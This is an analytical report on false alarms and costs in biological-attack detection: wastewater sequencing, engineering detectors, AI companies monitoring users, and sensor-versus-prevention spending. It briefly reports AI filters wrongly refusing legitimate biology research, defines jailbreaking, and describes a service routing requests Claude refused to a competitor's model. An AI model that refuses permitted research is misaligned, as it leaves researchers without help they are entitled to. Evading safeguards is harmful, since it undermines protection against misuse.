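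A typical sample from the CASPER wastewater network contains about a billion pairs of fragments, so an error rate of 10% would produce 100 million false flags. An error rate of one in a million would still produce 1,000. A practical system could reduce the number by requiring many flagged fragments to fit together. But a high score on a test with equal numbers of normal and unusual sequences is weak evidence of how the model would perform when almost every sequence is normal.

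METAGENE-1 also did well at separating fragments of human viruses from other material, with an average score of 93, where 100 is perfect. However, its developers had used existing software and databases to decide which fragments came from human viruses. The test therefore measured how well the model could reproduce their results, not whether it could recognise a virus missing from the databases.

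*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon project, tested an approach that needs fewer resources. The team trained small classifiers on the internal activity of Evo 2, an existing model trained on DNA from many forms of life, to recognise genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or help them cause disease.

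The main measure was the chance that a classifier would score a randomly chosen gene of the target kind higher than a randomly chosen gene of any other kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The best classifier scored 0.977 for antibiotic resistance, and a simpler one scored 0.833 for genes that help bacteria cause disease. On 1,340 simulated short fragments, which are closer to what a sequencing machine produces, the simpler classifier scored 0.898 for resistance.

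Half the examples in each of these tests were positive. Suppose the scores for short fragments follow two bell curves, and a user sets the threshold to falsely flag only one ordinary fragment in a million. The classifier would then find about one resistance fragment in 650. Guntoro and colleagues suggest using the method as a quick first check and say it still needs testing on real samples.

Even a correct flag may have nothing to do with an attack. The resistance genes in the test came from bacteria in chickens' guts and on human skin, where they occur naturally. Unfamiliar sequences are also usually harmless. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that novelty alone does not show that a sequence can cause disease.

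Growth might be a better sign of danger than novelty, because a spreading infection should become more common in sewage from week to week. Software could in principle look for any exponentially growing sequence without needing to know what it is. But the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reported that too many short sequences were growing this way for the software to piece together. The observatory, now part of SecureBio, turned to methods it could put into use sooner.

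### Detecting genetic engineering

Signs of deliberate engineering are more specific than novelty, and software for finding them has had more realistic tests. GUARDIAN, a system developed for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, uses several programs that each look for such signs in a different way. In *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* by Adler, Bader and colleagues (2024), a separate team supplied 60 samples with inserted DNA and 40 without, and didn't reveal which were engineered.

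Accepting a flag from any one program would have caused false alarms for about 29 of the 40 samples without inserts. Requiring two programs to find the same sign reduced the false alarms to two and still detected 37 of the 60 engineered samples. Experts who reviewed the flags instead detected 39, but they wrongly accepted eight others and took five days, while the automated comparison took less than two hours.

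Most of the programs performed poorly on their own. One way to score them is to subtract the share of ordinary samples wrongly flagged from the share of engineered samples found, so that random guessing scores zero. Most scored 0.1 or less and the best scored 0.3, but together they scored 0.57. This is good evidence that combining detectors with different weaknesses can produce much better results.

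A much larger share of flags would be wrong in routine surveillance, where engineered organisms are rare. In the test, 37 of the 39 flags were correct. If only one sample in 10,000 were engineered, the same error rates would make only about one flag in 800 correct. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because two false alarms in 40 non-engineered samples are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 17%.

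SecureBio's software looks for engineered viruses in wastewater, a more difficult material than most of GUARDIAN's samples. For the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Testing Genetic Engineering Detection with Spike-Ins* (2024), researchers divided a wastewater sample into four portions and added a different engineered viral particle to each of three. The software detected all three particles. It flagged 79% to 89% of the fragments that contained a recognisable sign of engineering, and flagged nothing in the untreated portion.

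Finding all three is encouraging, but the lack of false flags in the untreated portion means little. By July 2025 the software had processed 892 billion pairs of fragments in live use and flagged 413 groups for people to review, or about one flag for every 2.2 billion pairs. If false flags occurred at that rate, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in the untreated portion, which had only 840 million pairs.

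The live count is some of the best evidence on false flags from AI-era surveillance because it comes from real sewage and sequencing machines. Most of the 413 flags were errors, but 43 correctly identified harmless engineered material. Those 43 still count as false alarms, as do BioWatch's correct readings of a harmless bacterium. But unlike BioWatch's readings, SecureBio's flags go to its own analysts first, and most need never reach a health official.

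### Making alarms cheaper to investigate

Reviewing those flags became a problem as sequencing increased. In April 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory announced funding for three large sequencing runs a week, each producing up to about 25 billion pairs of fragments. At the earlier rate, that would mean about 35 flags a week. By March 2026, SecureBio was using leading language models, with a search tool and written criteria, to handle the clear-cut cases. This cut human reviewers' work by about 80%, which would leave them with about seven of the 35 flags.

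The saving is large, but it does not mean that health officials receive 80% fewer false alarms, because an expert would have dismissed most of the clear-cut cases anyway. SecureBio also did not report how often the models dismissed something an expert would have investigated. Such a mistake could cancel the benefit of having detected an attack.

A three-month live test at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar benefit with ordinary health data. Its Delphi group collects up to five million figures a day on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Standard statistical methods had produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, so reviewers gave up on them and searched the data by hand. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the alerts with software that ranks the figures by how far they depart from expected values. Reviewers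 start at the top of the list and stop when the results are no longer worth their time.

Reviewers recorded notable events 54 times faster with the full system than with their previous method, and up to 49 in a session instead of one or two. The previous method was searching by hand, not using a working alert system. The full system was about five times as fast as a simpler display of the same kind of ranking. The events included data errors as well as possible outbreaks, and nobody measured how many outbreaks the reviewers missed. The test therefore shows that ranking saves time, but not that it detects more attacks or reduces false alarms.

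If AI makes false alarms cheaper to investigate, it can make sense to accept more of them. In the threshold model, cutting the cost of a false alarm from $1 million to $200,000 has the same effect on the best threshold as a fivefold rise in attack probability. At p = 0.3%, detection again rises from 43% to 74%. False alarms become nearly six times as common, but their total cost rises only from $5.5 million to $6.2 million a year. This works only if AI reduces the whole cost of a false alarm. Software can make it cheaper to check a sequence or a rise in fever cases, but it cannot recover the cost of closing an airport.

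Faster checks would also help when an alarm is real. If AI brought treatment forward from day 3 to day 2 in half of all attacks, and each time saved $7.5 billion as in the 1997 anthrax model, the faster treatment would be worth about $11 million a year at p = 0.3% and $56 million at p = 1.5%, even if AI prevented no false alarms. But officials would have to use the extra day. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) warns that health agencies without a clear plan may fail to act on sequencing results, or may overreact to false alarms and lose public trust.

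### Testing against attacks that have not happened

All these methods lack data on real attacks, because there have been almost none. Developers can train software on natural outbreaks, but those spread through a population, whereas an airborne release infects thousands of people at once. They can also add simulated attacks to real health records, as McBrien and colleagues did, but the results depend on the simulation. Software trained on their simulated pattern of anthrax cases might be slow to detect the different pattern in the 1997 model.

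Sequence data have similar gaps. *Computational methods of genetic engineering detection* (Belenky, 2022) found no good test set for comparing detection methods, and warned that databases of supposedly natural sequences contained many engineered ones. Software trained on these mislabeled sequences may learn to ignore signs of engineering. It may also flag a harmless organism as suspicious if the database doesn't include it. GUARDIAN's two false alarms probably arose this way, since its training data had few examples of the strains involved.

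The background data also change. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a new rule for recording hospital admissions, which could cause software to report an outbreak if it does not account for the rule. Their team adjusted the system about once a month as the data changed and insisted that people check its findings. An error rate measured one year may therefore be wrong the next, even if nobody changes the software.

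Even without these problems, nobody could confirm the most ambitious target, no more than 0.0135 false alarms a year, by watching a system operate. The system would have to run for about 222 years without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it met the target. Showing with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once a year would take only three years without one.

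## What new false alarms and costs could AI bring?

AI software can make alarms easier to sort but still leave officials with more of them. It lets health departments watch far more data, and it makes fake reports easier to write. AI companies have also begun to monitor their own users for signs of biological weapons work, which creates a new kind of alarm. Watching more data and monitoring users already produce extra alarms. The case that outbreak hoaxes and too much trust in software are dangerous still rests mostly on argument and on evidence from other fields.

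### More comparisons, more coincidences

A test that is rarely wrong still produces many false alarms if software runs it often enough. Suppose a health department's software checks 50 kinds of symptom in 200 districts every day. That makes 10,000 comparisons, and if each has a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, the department will get about ten false alarms a day. If each takes half a day to investigate, the work will occupy five people every day, whereas Burkom and colleagues described departments with one or two people.

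The department could raise its threshold until it expects only one false alarm a year, but it would then miss more attacks. The table's figures apply if readings follow a bell curve and an attack shifts just one reading, by 4 standard deviations.

| Comparisons a day | False alarms a year if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance | Threshold that gives one false alarm a year | Attacks detected at that threshold |
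|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 89% |
| 100 | 37 | 4.0 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 3,650 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 365,000 | 5.8 | 3% |

More data helps only if an attack would show up in it. Carnegie Mellon's reviewers gave up on standard methods because those methods produced too many alerts.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when the same signal appears two days in a row. With 10,000 daily comparisons and the original one in 1,000 chance, false alarms would fall from 3,650 a year to about four, and the system would still detect 67% of attacks whose signal lasts both days. However, the response to a real attack would start a day later. The calculation also assumes that coincidences on successive days are independent. In real health records, an unusual Monday is often followed by an unusual Tuesday, so false alarms would fall by less.

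### Harmless engineered organisms

Some alarms correctly identify genetic engineering that is harmless, and better software cannot remove them. Of the 413 flags from SecureBio's wastewater software, 43 were of this kind, or about one for every 21 billion pairs of genetic fragments. At the planned maximum of 75 billion pairs a week, there would be three or four such alarms a week. If harmless engineered material in sewage became four times as common, there would be about 14 a week.

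AI gives some reason to expect such growth. Kaelber describes a small company that used AI to redesign a harmless virus so that it could carry gene therapy into the brain. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. But these examples show research activity, and much of what laboratories make never reaches a sewer. A rise in the background is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has confirmed it with a count from sewage.

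A shared register of approved gene therapies, vaccines and laboratory strains would let software recognise many harmless sequences immediately. SecureBio could explain its mumps finding because the virus matched a known vaccine strain. A fuller register would require companies to reveal designs they may prefer to keep secret, and someone would have to pay to keep it current.

### Fake outbreaks and fake threats

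A language model can quickly fake a nurse's worried post, a local news story and a message to a health department, each in a different style. Software that gathers outbreak reports from public sources might treat them as three independent warnings.

Suppose each of three sources wrongly reports a strange illness one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on the same day about once in a billion days. If a hoaxer fakes reports from all three on one day in 10,000, false agreement becomes 100,000 times as common, and agreement between the sources is no longer strong evidence of an outbreak.

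The closest example to a faked outbreak in the companies' 2026 disclosures is political propaganda. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Russian state media used Claude to write propaganda that looked like independent journalism, including invented claims about an election in Moldova. People already use AI to fake news on serious subjects, so someone will probably use it to fake news of an outbreak. To learn how often such hoaxes cause false alarms, health agencies would need to count them separately from honest mistakes.

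Fake threats could also make real threats weaker evidence of an attack. In the earlier example, intelligence agencies put the chance of an attack on a particular city that week at 1%, so an air-sampler alarm there had a 44% chance of being real. If hoax threats became 100 times as common and the agencies could not tell them from real ones, the same threat would imply only about a 0.01% chance of an attack, and the alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being real.

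Officials can guard against false alarms by speaking to a named doctor or hospital before they count a report. This is easy where they have good contacts but slow elsewhere. Ignoring all reports from strangers would be risky, because a stranger may be the first person to notice a real outbreak.

### AI companies as detectors

A company that runs an AI model may be able to notice someone preparing an attack months before a release, when air samplers and hospitals have nothing to detect. OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that, for threats of violence, an automated system flags an account and human reviewers decide whether the user broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. NTI's *Risky Business* describes OpenAI's similar monitoring of users' conversations about biology, with reports to the police only in extreme cases.

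Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest public account of such monitoring so far. It describes five cases of biological research that worried the company.

| What the user wanted help with | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for research that would make chikungunya virus more harmful | Blocked the requests, which led to a wider investigation |
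| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| A grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox resists immunity | Allowed it; the Opus 5 model drafted the application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, with painkillers as one aim | Largely allowed it |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it, although the user wanted the toxins' identities kept vague in progress reports |

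Anthropic banned the accounts. In the chikungunya case, it also notified government authorities and the other affected AI companies, but the people running the service that gave researchers access to Claude returned within days. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, and did not claim that the researchers intended harm.

Specialists disagreed about what the company had found. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious, saying that nobody could determine from these cases whether the research had any link to a weapons programme (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The organisms already threaten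 public health, and the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases. Researchers who hid their location may have wanted secrecy, or may only have wanted a tool that Anthropic does not offer in their country.

Koblentz's caution fits the published evidence better, although Anthropic has seen conversations that outsiders have not. If he is right, some or all of the five may resemble BioWatch's alarms over harmless bacteria, where the monitoring correctly identified the biology but there was no attack. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. As Gounder points out, the company did not say how many of the rest were worrying, so outsiders cannot calculate its false-alarm rate.

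### One attacker among a billion users

The base-rate problem is severe for a service with a billion users. Suppose ten of them plan a biological attack in a given year, and monitoring flags five.

| Innocent users flagged in a year | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 22 million | 45 | 10% |

Human review can move a company from the first row to the second. Spending half an hour on each of 100,000 flags would take about 28 full-time reviewers. If they dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep all the real ones, 1 in 200 of the remaining flags will be real. Those odds are far better than the 1 in 6,700 chance that a BioWatch alarm is real in the worked example when p is 0.3%. But someone would still have to investigate about 1,000 innocent people a year.

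Actual numbers may be of a similar magnitude. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says hundreds of users had asked such questions since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended their accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Some of these people were presumably curious or testing the model, and the article does not say how many, if any, planned to hurt someone.

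A mass shooting in Canada shows why an AI company might start reporting more users to the police. OpenAI banned the suspect's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". About eight months later, police alleged that she had killed eight people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI then promised to report credible threats even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. This lower threshold should catch more real attackers, but it will also lead to more police reports about innocent people.

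An alert from an AI company would be most useful to health officials if it made another alarm easier to believe. Suppose one in 200 such alerts is real, and an alert warns of an attack on a particular city in a particular week. A BioWatch alarm there that week would have a 28% chance of being real, compared with 0.015% without the alert. The alert adds this much because the two systems' false alarms have different causes. Harmless soil bacteria can set off BioWatch, but they don't affect what people ask chatbots. However, the alert would have to reach officials in time and include a place and a date. Anthropic's five published cases concerned research and didn't include either.

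Monitoring also covers only the attackers who use a monitored model. In the chikungunya case, the service's developers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment in which 61.5% of the biology tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so people can run them without a company monitoring their use. Gounder quotes Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University, who praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but regretted that both were voluntary. Voluntary monitoring could end if a company changes its policy.

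### Researchers stopped by mistake

Companies' filters also stop legitimate researchers. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. The company expects some mistakes to remain, and it still diverts professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The 85% figure doesn't measure what share of the remaining diversions are harmless.

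Individual researchers have described how AI refusals affect their work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who said of using leading AI models in May 2026, "my daily experience is one of frustration." In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work on preventing disease. A user of OpenAI's forum makes a similar complaint about ordinary academic work in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. They also involve refused answers, which do much less harm than a mistaken report to the police.

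Standard tests can measure wrongful refusals more systematically. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models that includes 144 harmless questions a model should always answer, some of them close to dangerous subjects. A low refusal rate on these questions would be reassuring, though researchers' real questions may be longer and harder to judge.

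The companies' main remedy is to verify who the user is. Anthropic has a programme that gives life science professionals less restrictive safeguards, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises access for trusted institutions. Verification could also improve the monitoring. If it allowed nine in ten false flags to be cleared automatically, the odds that a remaining flag was real would rise tenfold. But it creates paperwork for everyone and excludes some people, including independent researchers and those in countries the companies do not serve. It would do little about an attacker who is a trusted employee of a real laboratory.

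### Trusting the software too much

Software can report high confidence in an alarm that is almost certainly false. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of simulated attack days and ordinary days. In that training set, a reading that is 19 times as common on attack days as on ordinary ones correctly gets a 95% chance of being an attack. In use, with p at 0.3% a year, the chance of an attack on any one day is about 1 in 122,000. The detector still reports 95% for the same reading, although the actual chance of an attack is then about 1 in 6,400.

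An official who too readily accepts AI software's warning of an attack might order mass treatment. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have observed it in pilots and doctors. It could plausibly affect health officials too, because they would have little experience of real attacks to check the software's answer against. The trials of AI at SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon did not measure the size of this effect.

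Developers could correct the displayed figure by including a realistic attack probability. But someone would have to choose that probability, and the screen would nearly always show a tiny number, which staff might learn to ignore. It might work better to show how much more likely an attack has become, alongside the action each level justifies.

Unexplained alarms delay the response. A positive BioWatch test identifies an organism, which helps officials choose a medicine. An anomaly detector may show only that something in the air is unusual, so officials would have more to check before acting. Displaying the measurements behind each alarm would help, but analysts would need time and training to interpret them. Simpler software is often easier to explain, though it may detect less.

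People may also trust the software when it dismisses an alarm. At SecureBio's planned scale, its language models would dismiss or settle about 28 flags a week without a person examining them. Checking a random tenth of those would add about three reviews a week to the seven flags already left for people. These checks would reveal common mistakes, but attacks are too rare to turn up in them. To test whether the models would dismiss a real attack, staff would have to plant realistic examples and make sure nobody mistook one for an emergency.

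### Staff, data and privacy

Extra staff would add little to the cost of a national programme. If the 28 reviewers in the billion-user example each cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $4.2 million. Adding that to the cost of the $80 million detector would raise its break-even probability from 1.37% to about 1.44%. A local health department with two employees would find it much harder, because even if it received the software free, it would have to investigate the alarms and keep the system up to date.

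The loss of privacy is harder to put in dollars. In the billion-user example, reviewers read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people to find five attackers. Anthropic argues that companies need to verify users and keep enough data to identify misuse. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case used a service under which the AI provider keeps no record of conversations. Restricting such services would make monitoring easier, but honest customers also use them to protect medical or commercial secrets. One compromise would be to keep records for a short time and open them only after an automated flag, but this would lose evidence about plans that develop slowly.

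Health surveillance intrudes less on privacy when it combines many people's data. A sewage sample from a large treatment plant mixes material from thousands of households, while a wearable device records data about one person's body all day. Sequencing a nasal swab can also read the donor's own DNA. To protect privacy, laboratories can pool swabs before testing and delete the human sequences, but after a positive result from a pool they would have to test people again to find out who was infected.

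## Should the next dollar go to sensors, response or prevention?

If attacks become five times as likely, a sensor network, a medicine stockpile and a law on AI safeguards all become about five times as valuable. Officials therefore have a reason to spend more on defence, but they can't use the increase to decide what to spend it on. They need to know how much harm each option would avoid for its cost, and how it would change the value of the others.

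### What a day is worth

In the 1997 anthrax model, starting treatment on day 2 instead of day 3 saves $7.5 billion per attack. The saving is the same whether officials gain the day by using an air sampler or by handing out antibiotics faster, but the sampler helps only in attacks it detects.

Suppose treatment would start on day 3 if doctors had to discover the attack themselves. Sensors that get treatment to people a day sooner in half of attacks would save an average of $3.75 billion per attack. Faster dispensing would gain a day in every attack and save $7.5 billion. If the chance of an attack is 0.3% a year, officials could justify spending about $11 million a year on the sensors and $22.5 million on faster dispensing. If it is 1.5%, they could justify about $56 million and $112.5 million.

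Sensors can be worth more than faster dispensing if they give more than a day of extra warning. Suppose doctors recognise the attack on day 3 and medicine takes two days to reach people, so treatment starts on day 5. Sensors would raise the alarm on day 1 in half of attacks. The table shows the average saving per attack, compared with having no treatment programme.

| Who detects the attack | Medicine takes two days | Medicine takes one day |
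|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Doctors, and sensors in half of attacks | $5.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

Sensors alone add $3.2 billion in value per attack, and delivering medicine a day sooner adds $2.1 billion. Buying both adds $8.0 billion, which is $2.7 billion more than the two separate gains, because treatment can then begin before the day most people fall ill. Each therefore makes the other more valuable. A city that already has sensors gains $4.8 billion per attack from the faster medicine, more than twice as much as a city without them.

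Slower delivery makes sensors less valuable. If medicine takes three days to arrive, two days' warning saves only $3.2 billion in each attack that the sensors detect, and the probability of attack at which the $80 million system breaks even rises from 1.4% to 5%.

Faster diagnosis can replace part of what a sensor does. In a project at 18 British hospital sites, laboratories sequence samples from patients with severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis took an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report. Such tests would be useful every winter as well as after an attack. If they allowed doctors to start treatment on day 3 instead of day 4, the sensors in the worked example would gain one day instead of two, and their p* would rise from 1.4% to 2.1%.

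Officials spend some of the delay deciding what to do, and that part may be the cheapest to shorten. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger for acting. They compared recent figures from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual, and advised waiting.

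That is one success, as told by the person who made the decision, but Britain's Exercise Pegasus also revealed a need for clearer roles in making decisions, especially for local officials. The exercise was a pandemic rehearsal with thousands of participants, and the UK government (2026) reported the finding in its March pandemic strategy. Settling decision-making roles in advance costs little and would help however officials learned of an attack.

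### When there is nothing to hand out

A warning saves few lives if the disease has no treatment. Officials could still tell people to stay home or wear masks, which would help against a contagious disease but do little for people who had already inhaled anthrax spores.

The US government has long had medicines for only some of the threats it worries about. Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 to guarantee a market for medicines that nobody would buy in normal times. By January 2013 the project had bought eight products, covering four of the 15 threats DHS had formally identified (Kadlec 2013, *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*). Its first contract, worth $877.5 million, was for an anthrax vaccine from a small company that had never licensed one. The company missed its deadlines, and two years later the government cancelled the contract, having paid only $1.5 million but received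 no vaccine.

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the federal agency that runs the national medicine stockpile and supports new products through its development arm, BARDA. By March 2026, regulators had approved 110 BARDA-supported products, up from 86 in January 2024. Keeping the products in stock is the harder problem. ASPR warns in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) that the stockpile's funding has not kept pace with its requirements. The agency has to replace anthrax antibiotics as they expire while also adding as many as 13 newly developed products by 2029. Without more money, it expects that some products with no commercial market could disappear.

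A sensor is worth less when the stockpile lacks medicine for the attack it detects. If the stockpile had effective medicine for only three in five of the attacks that the samplers would otherwise help with, the chain probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and p* would rise from 1.4% to 2.3%. Buying the missing medicine would restore the sensors' value and would also help in attacks that only doctors detect.

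### How far prevention could cut the risk

In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In that case, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%.

The experts then considered two kinds of prevention. In the first, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law would forbid releasing the most advanced models for anyone to download. In the second, major economies would require companies that sell custom DNA to check their customers and the sequences they order. With both in place, the experts' median estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% they gave without assuming any particular advance in AI.

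The next table applies these probabilities to the anthrax example to show how prevention and sensors affect each other. An attack costs $26.2 billion if nobody is treated in time and about $22 billion if treatment starts on day 4.

| Defences in place | Yearly attack probability | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.25% | $275 million |
| Sensors only | 1.25% | $202 million |
| Safeguards and DNA-order checks only | 0.4% | $88 million |
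| Both | 0.4% | $65 million |

Without the safeguards, the sensors are worth $73 million a year, nearly enough to cover their $80 million cost. Adding the safeguards cuts the sensors' value to $23 million, because there are fewer attacks to detect. The sensors also reduce the value of the safeguards, from $187 million a year to $137 million, because each attack prevented would have done less harm. Prevention and sensors are therefore partial substitutes, even though sensors and response are complements.

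Whether this ruins the case for sensors depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. At the government's official value, the two days gained are worth about $208 billion, and the sensors' expected benefit is still $416 million a year at an attack probability of 0.4%. Someone who uses that value and expects an attack as large as the one in the 1997 model could support both strong safeguards and air samplers.

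The forecast deserves caution because it concerns a policy nobody has tried and a hypothetical advance in AI. The experts also had an influenza virus in mind. Checks on DNA orders are meant to stop people from building an organism from purchased DNA, so they would probably reduce the risk from anthrax by less.

### Attacks that prevention would miss

The 0.4% estimate assumes that the most capable models stay closed. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense points out in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that people can also modify it and use it without any company watching. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but users of one early biological model added it back, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* from the Center for Strategic and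 International Studies (CSIS), a research group in Washington. Developers also can't recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Governments with weapons programmes do not need a company's chatbot and may be able to make their own DNA. Britain and four other European countries concluded that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a natural toxin. City air samplers and safeguards on AI models would do little against such a programme, so defence against it depends more on intelligence, doctors and forensic laboratories.

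Order checks can also miss dangerous sequences because most providers compare orders with lists of known threats. CSIS counts 63 agents and toxins on the main US list and about 150 once export controls are included. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites 2025 research in which most commercial screening programs failed to recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Providers can improve their screening software, but people designing sequences can also improve their tools.

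Neither the United States nor Britain has adopted all the measures that the forecast assumes. Britain's guidance on screening DNA orders is voluntary, and the UK government planned to decide within a year whether to make it law. Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that a bipartisan US Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January. The agreement that leading AI companies signed at the White House that month was also voluntary, and largely let them choose their own safeguards.

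If safeguards covered only part of the risk, the sensors would keep much of their value. Suppose the safeguards cut half of the 1.25% risk by the same proportion as in the forecast, but didn't affect the other half because it came from states and open-weight models. The total risk would fall to about 0.83%, and the sensors would be worth $48 million a year instead of $23 million.

### What the main proposals would buy

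CSIS puts prevention first because it considers model testing and DNA-order screening high-return and low-cost. Both apply to steps that many attackers would have to take, whichever city they targeted. CSIS wants the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to examine biological design tools as well as chatbots. It also wants screening to assess what a sequence might do, so that it can catch dangerous designs that don't match a listed sequence.

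The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has similar priorities. As CSIS describes it, the plan calls for stricter screening of DNA orders, a way for providers to share data, and government testing of models for biological risks. CSIS supports these aims but objects to the administration's proposed budget cuts for the testing centre and its parent agency, which would do much of this work.

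In *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and Michael McQuade propose building up every layer at once. They argue that attackers will be less inclined to try if they expect a quick and effective response. They would make model testing and DNA-order screening compulsory and set legal requirements for how much of the country biological monitoring covers and how fast it works. An early-warning trust fund would release emergency money automatically, and a readiness reserve would commit companies in advance to provide laboratories, computing power and manufacturing in a crisis.

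The worked example most clearly supports the trust fund and the reserve, because both could shorten the time between an alarm and treatment. The deterrence argument is weaker because it depends on attackers knowing about the defences and caring whether the attack succeeds on a large scale, and there is no good evidence on how often either is true. Sherwood-Randall and McQuade also recommend taking all the measures together, so their plan is less helpful to a legislator who can afford only some of them.

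The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense likewise wants investment in every layer, because it sees gaps that no single measure can close. It would spend on AI for surveillance, diagnosis and drug discovery as well as on safeguards. Those gaps are a good reason to spread the whole budget across layers, but they don't show which layer most needs the next dollar.

In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, Friedrichs introduces a second CSIS group, which drew up a shorter list of urgent steps for surveillance, laboratory safety and response. The group's recommendations, reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2026), begin with a White House office that would combine the agencies' biodefence plans into one budget. This office could at least compare sensors with stockpiles before paying for either. Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, likes many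 of the recommendations but sees almost no chance that the government will adopt them.

Other proposals favour protections such as better building ventilation and air filters, which work without anyone detecting the attack, identifying the organism or deciding to act. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that federal programmes are too focused on drugs and on an outdated list of threats. It recommends that Congress stop tying Project BioShield to that list and that officials regularly look for promising technologies other than medicines.

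If cleaner indoor air reduced infections in an anthrax attack by a tenth, it would save about $2.2 billion per attack, compared with an average of $5.85 billion for the sensors. With a 1.25% chance of an attack each year, that saving is worth $27.5 million a year, which would cover only a small part of the cost of new filters for a country's schools and offices. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections, and that benefit would probably have to justify most of the cost. It would also work on unlisted organisms and in towns without samplers, so the anthrax figure understates its value as a hedge.

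On balance, CSIS has the order right for the first few million dollars. Model testing, DNA-order checks and agreed decision rules cost little compared with a sensor network, and each helps with several kinds of attack. After that, a US city with samplers but slow delivery would gain more from speeding up delivery by a day than from adding samplers, provided the faster delivery doesn't cost too much. Given the example's $4.8 billion saving and an annual probability of 1.25%, gaining that day in all such cities would be worth about $60 million a year.

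### What governments are paying for

The United States already spends far more on response than on air sampling. These figures, from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* and the CDC budget table, include programmes for natural pandemics and for chemical and nuclear attacks.

| US programme | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA (developing medicines, vaccines and tests) | $1,050 million | $654 million |
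| Project BioShield (buying products that lack a commercial market) | $850 million | $725 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | $938 million |
| Hospital Preparedness Program grants | $240 million | $0 |
| CDC grants for state and local preparedness | $735 million | $350 million |
| CDC travel and port health | $58 million | $80 million |
| CDC pathogen sequencing | $43 million | $66 million |

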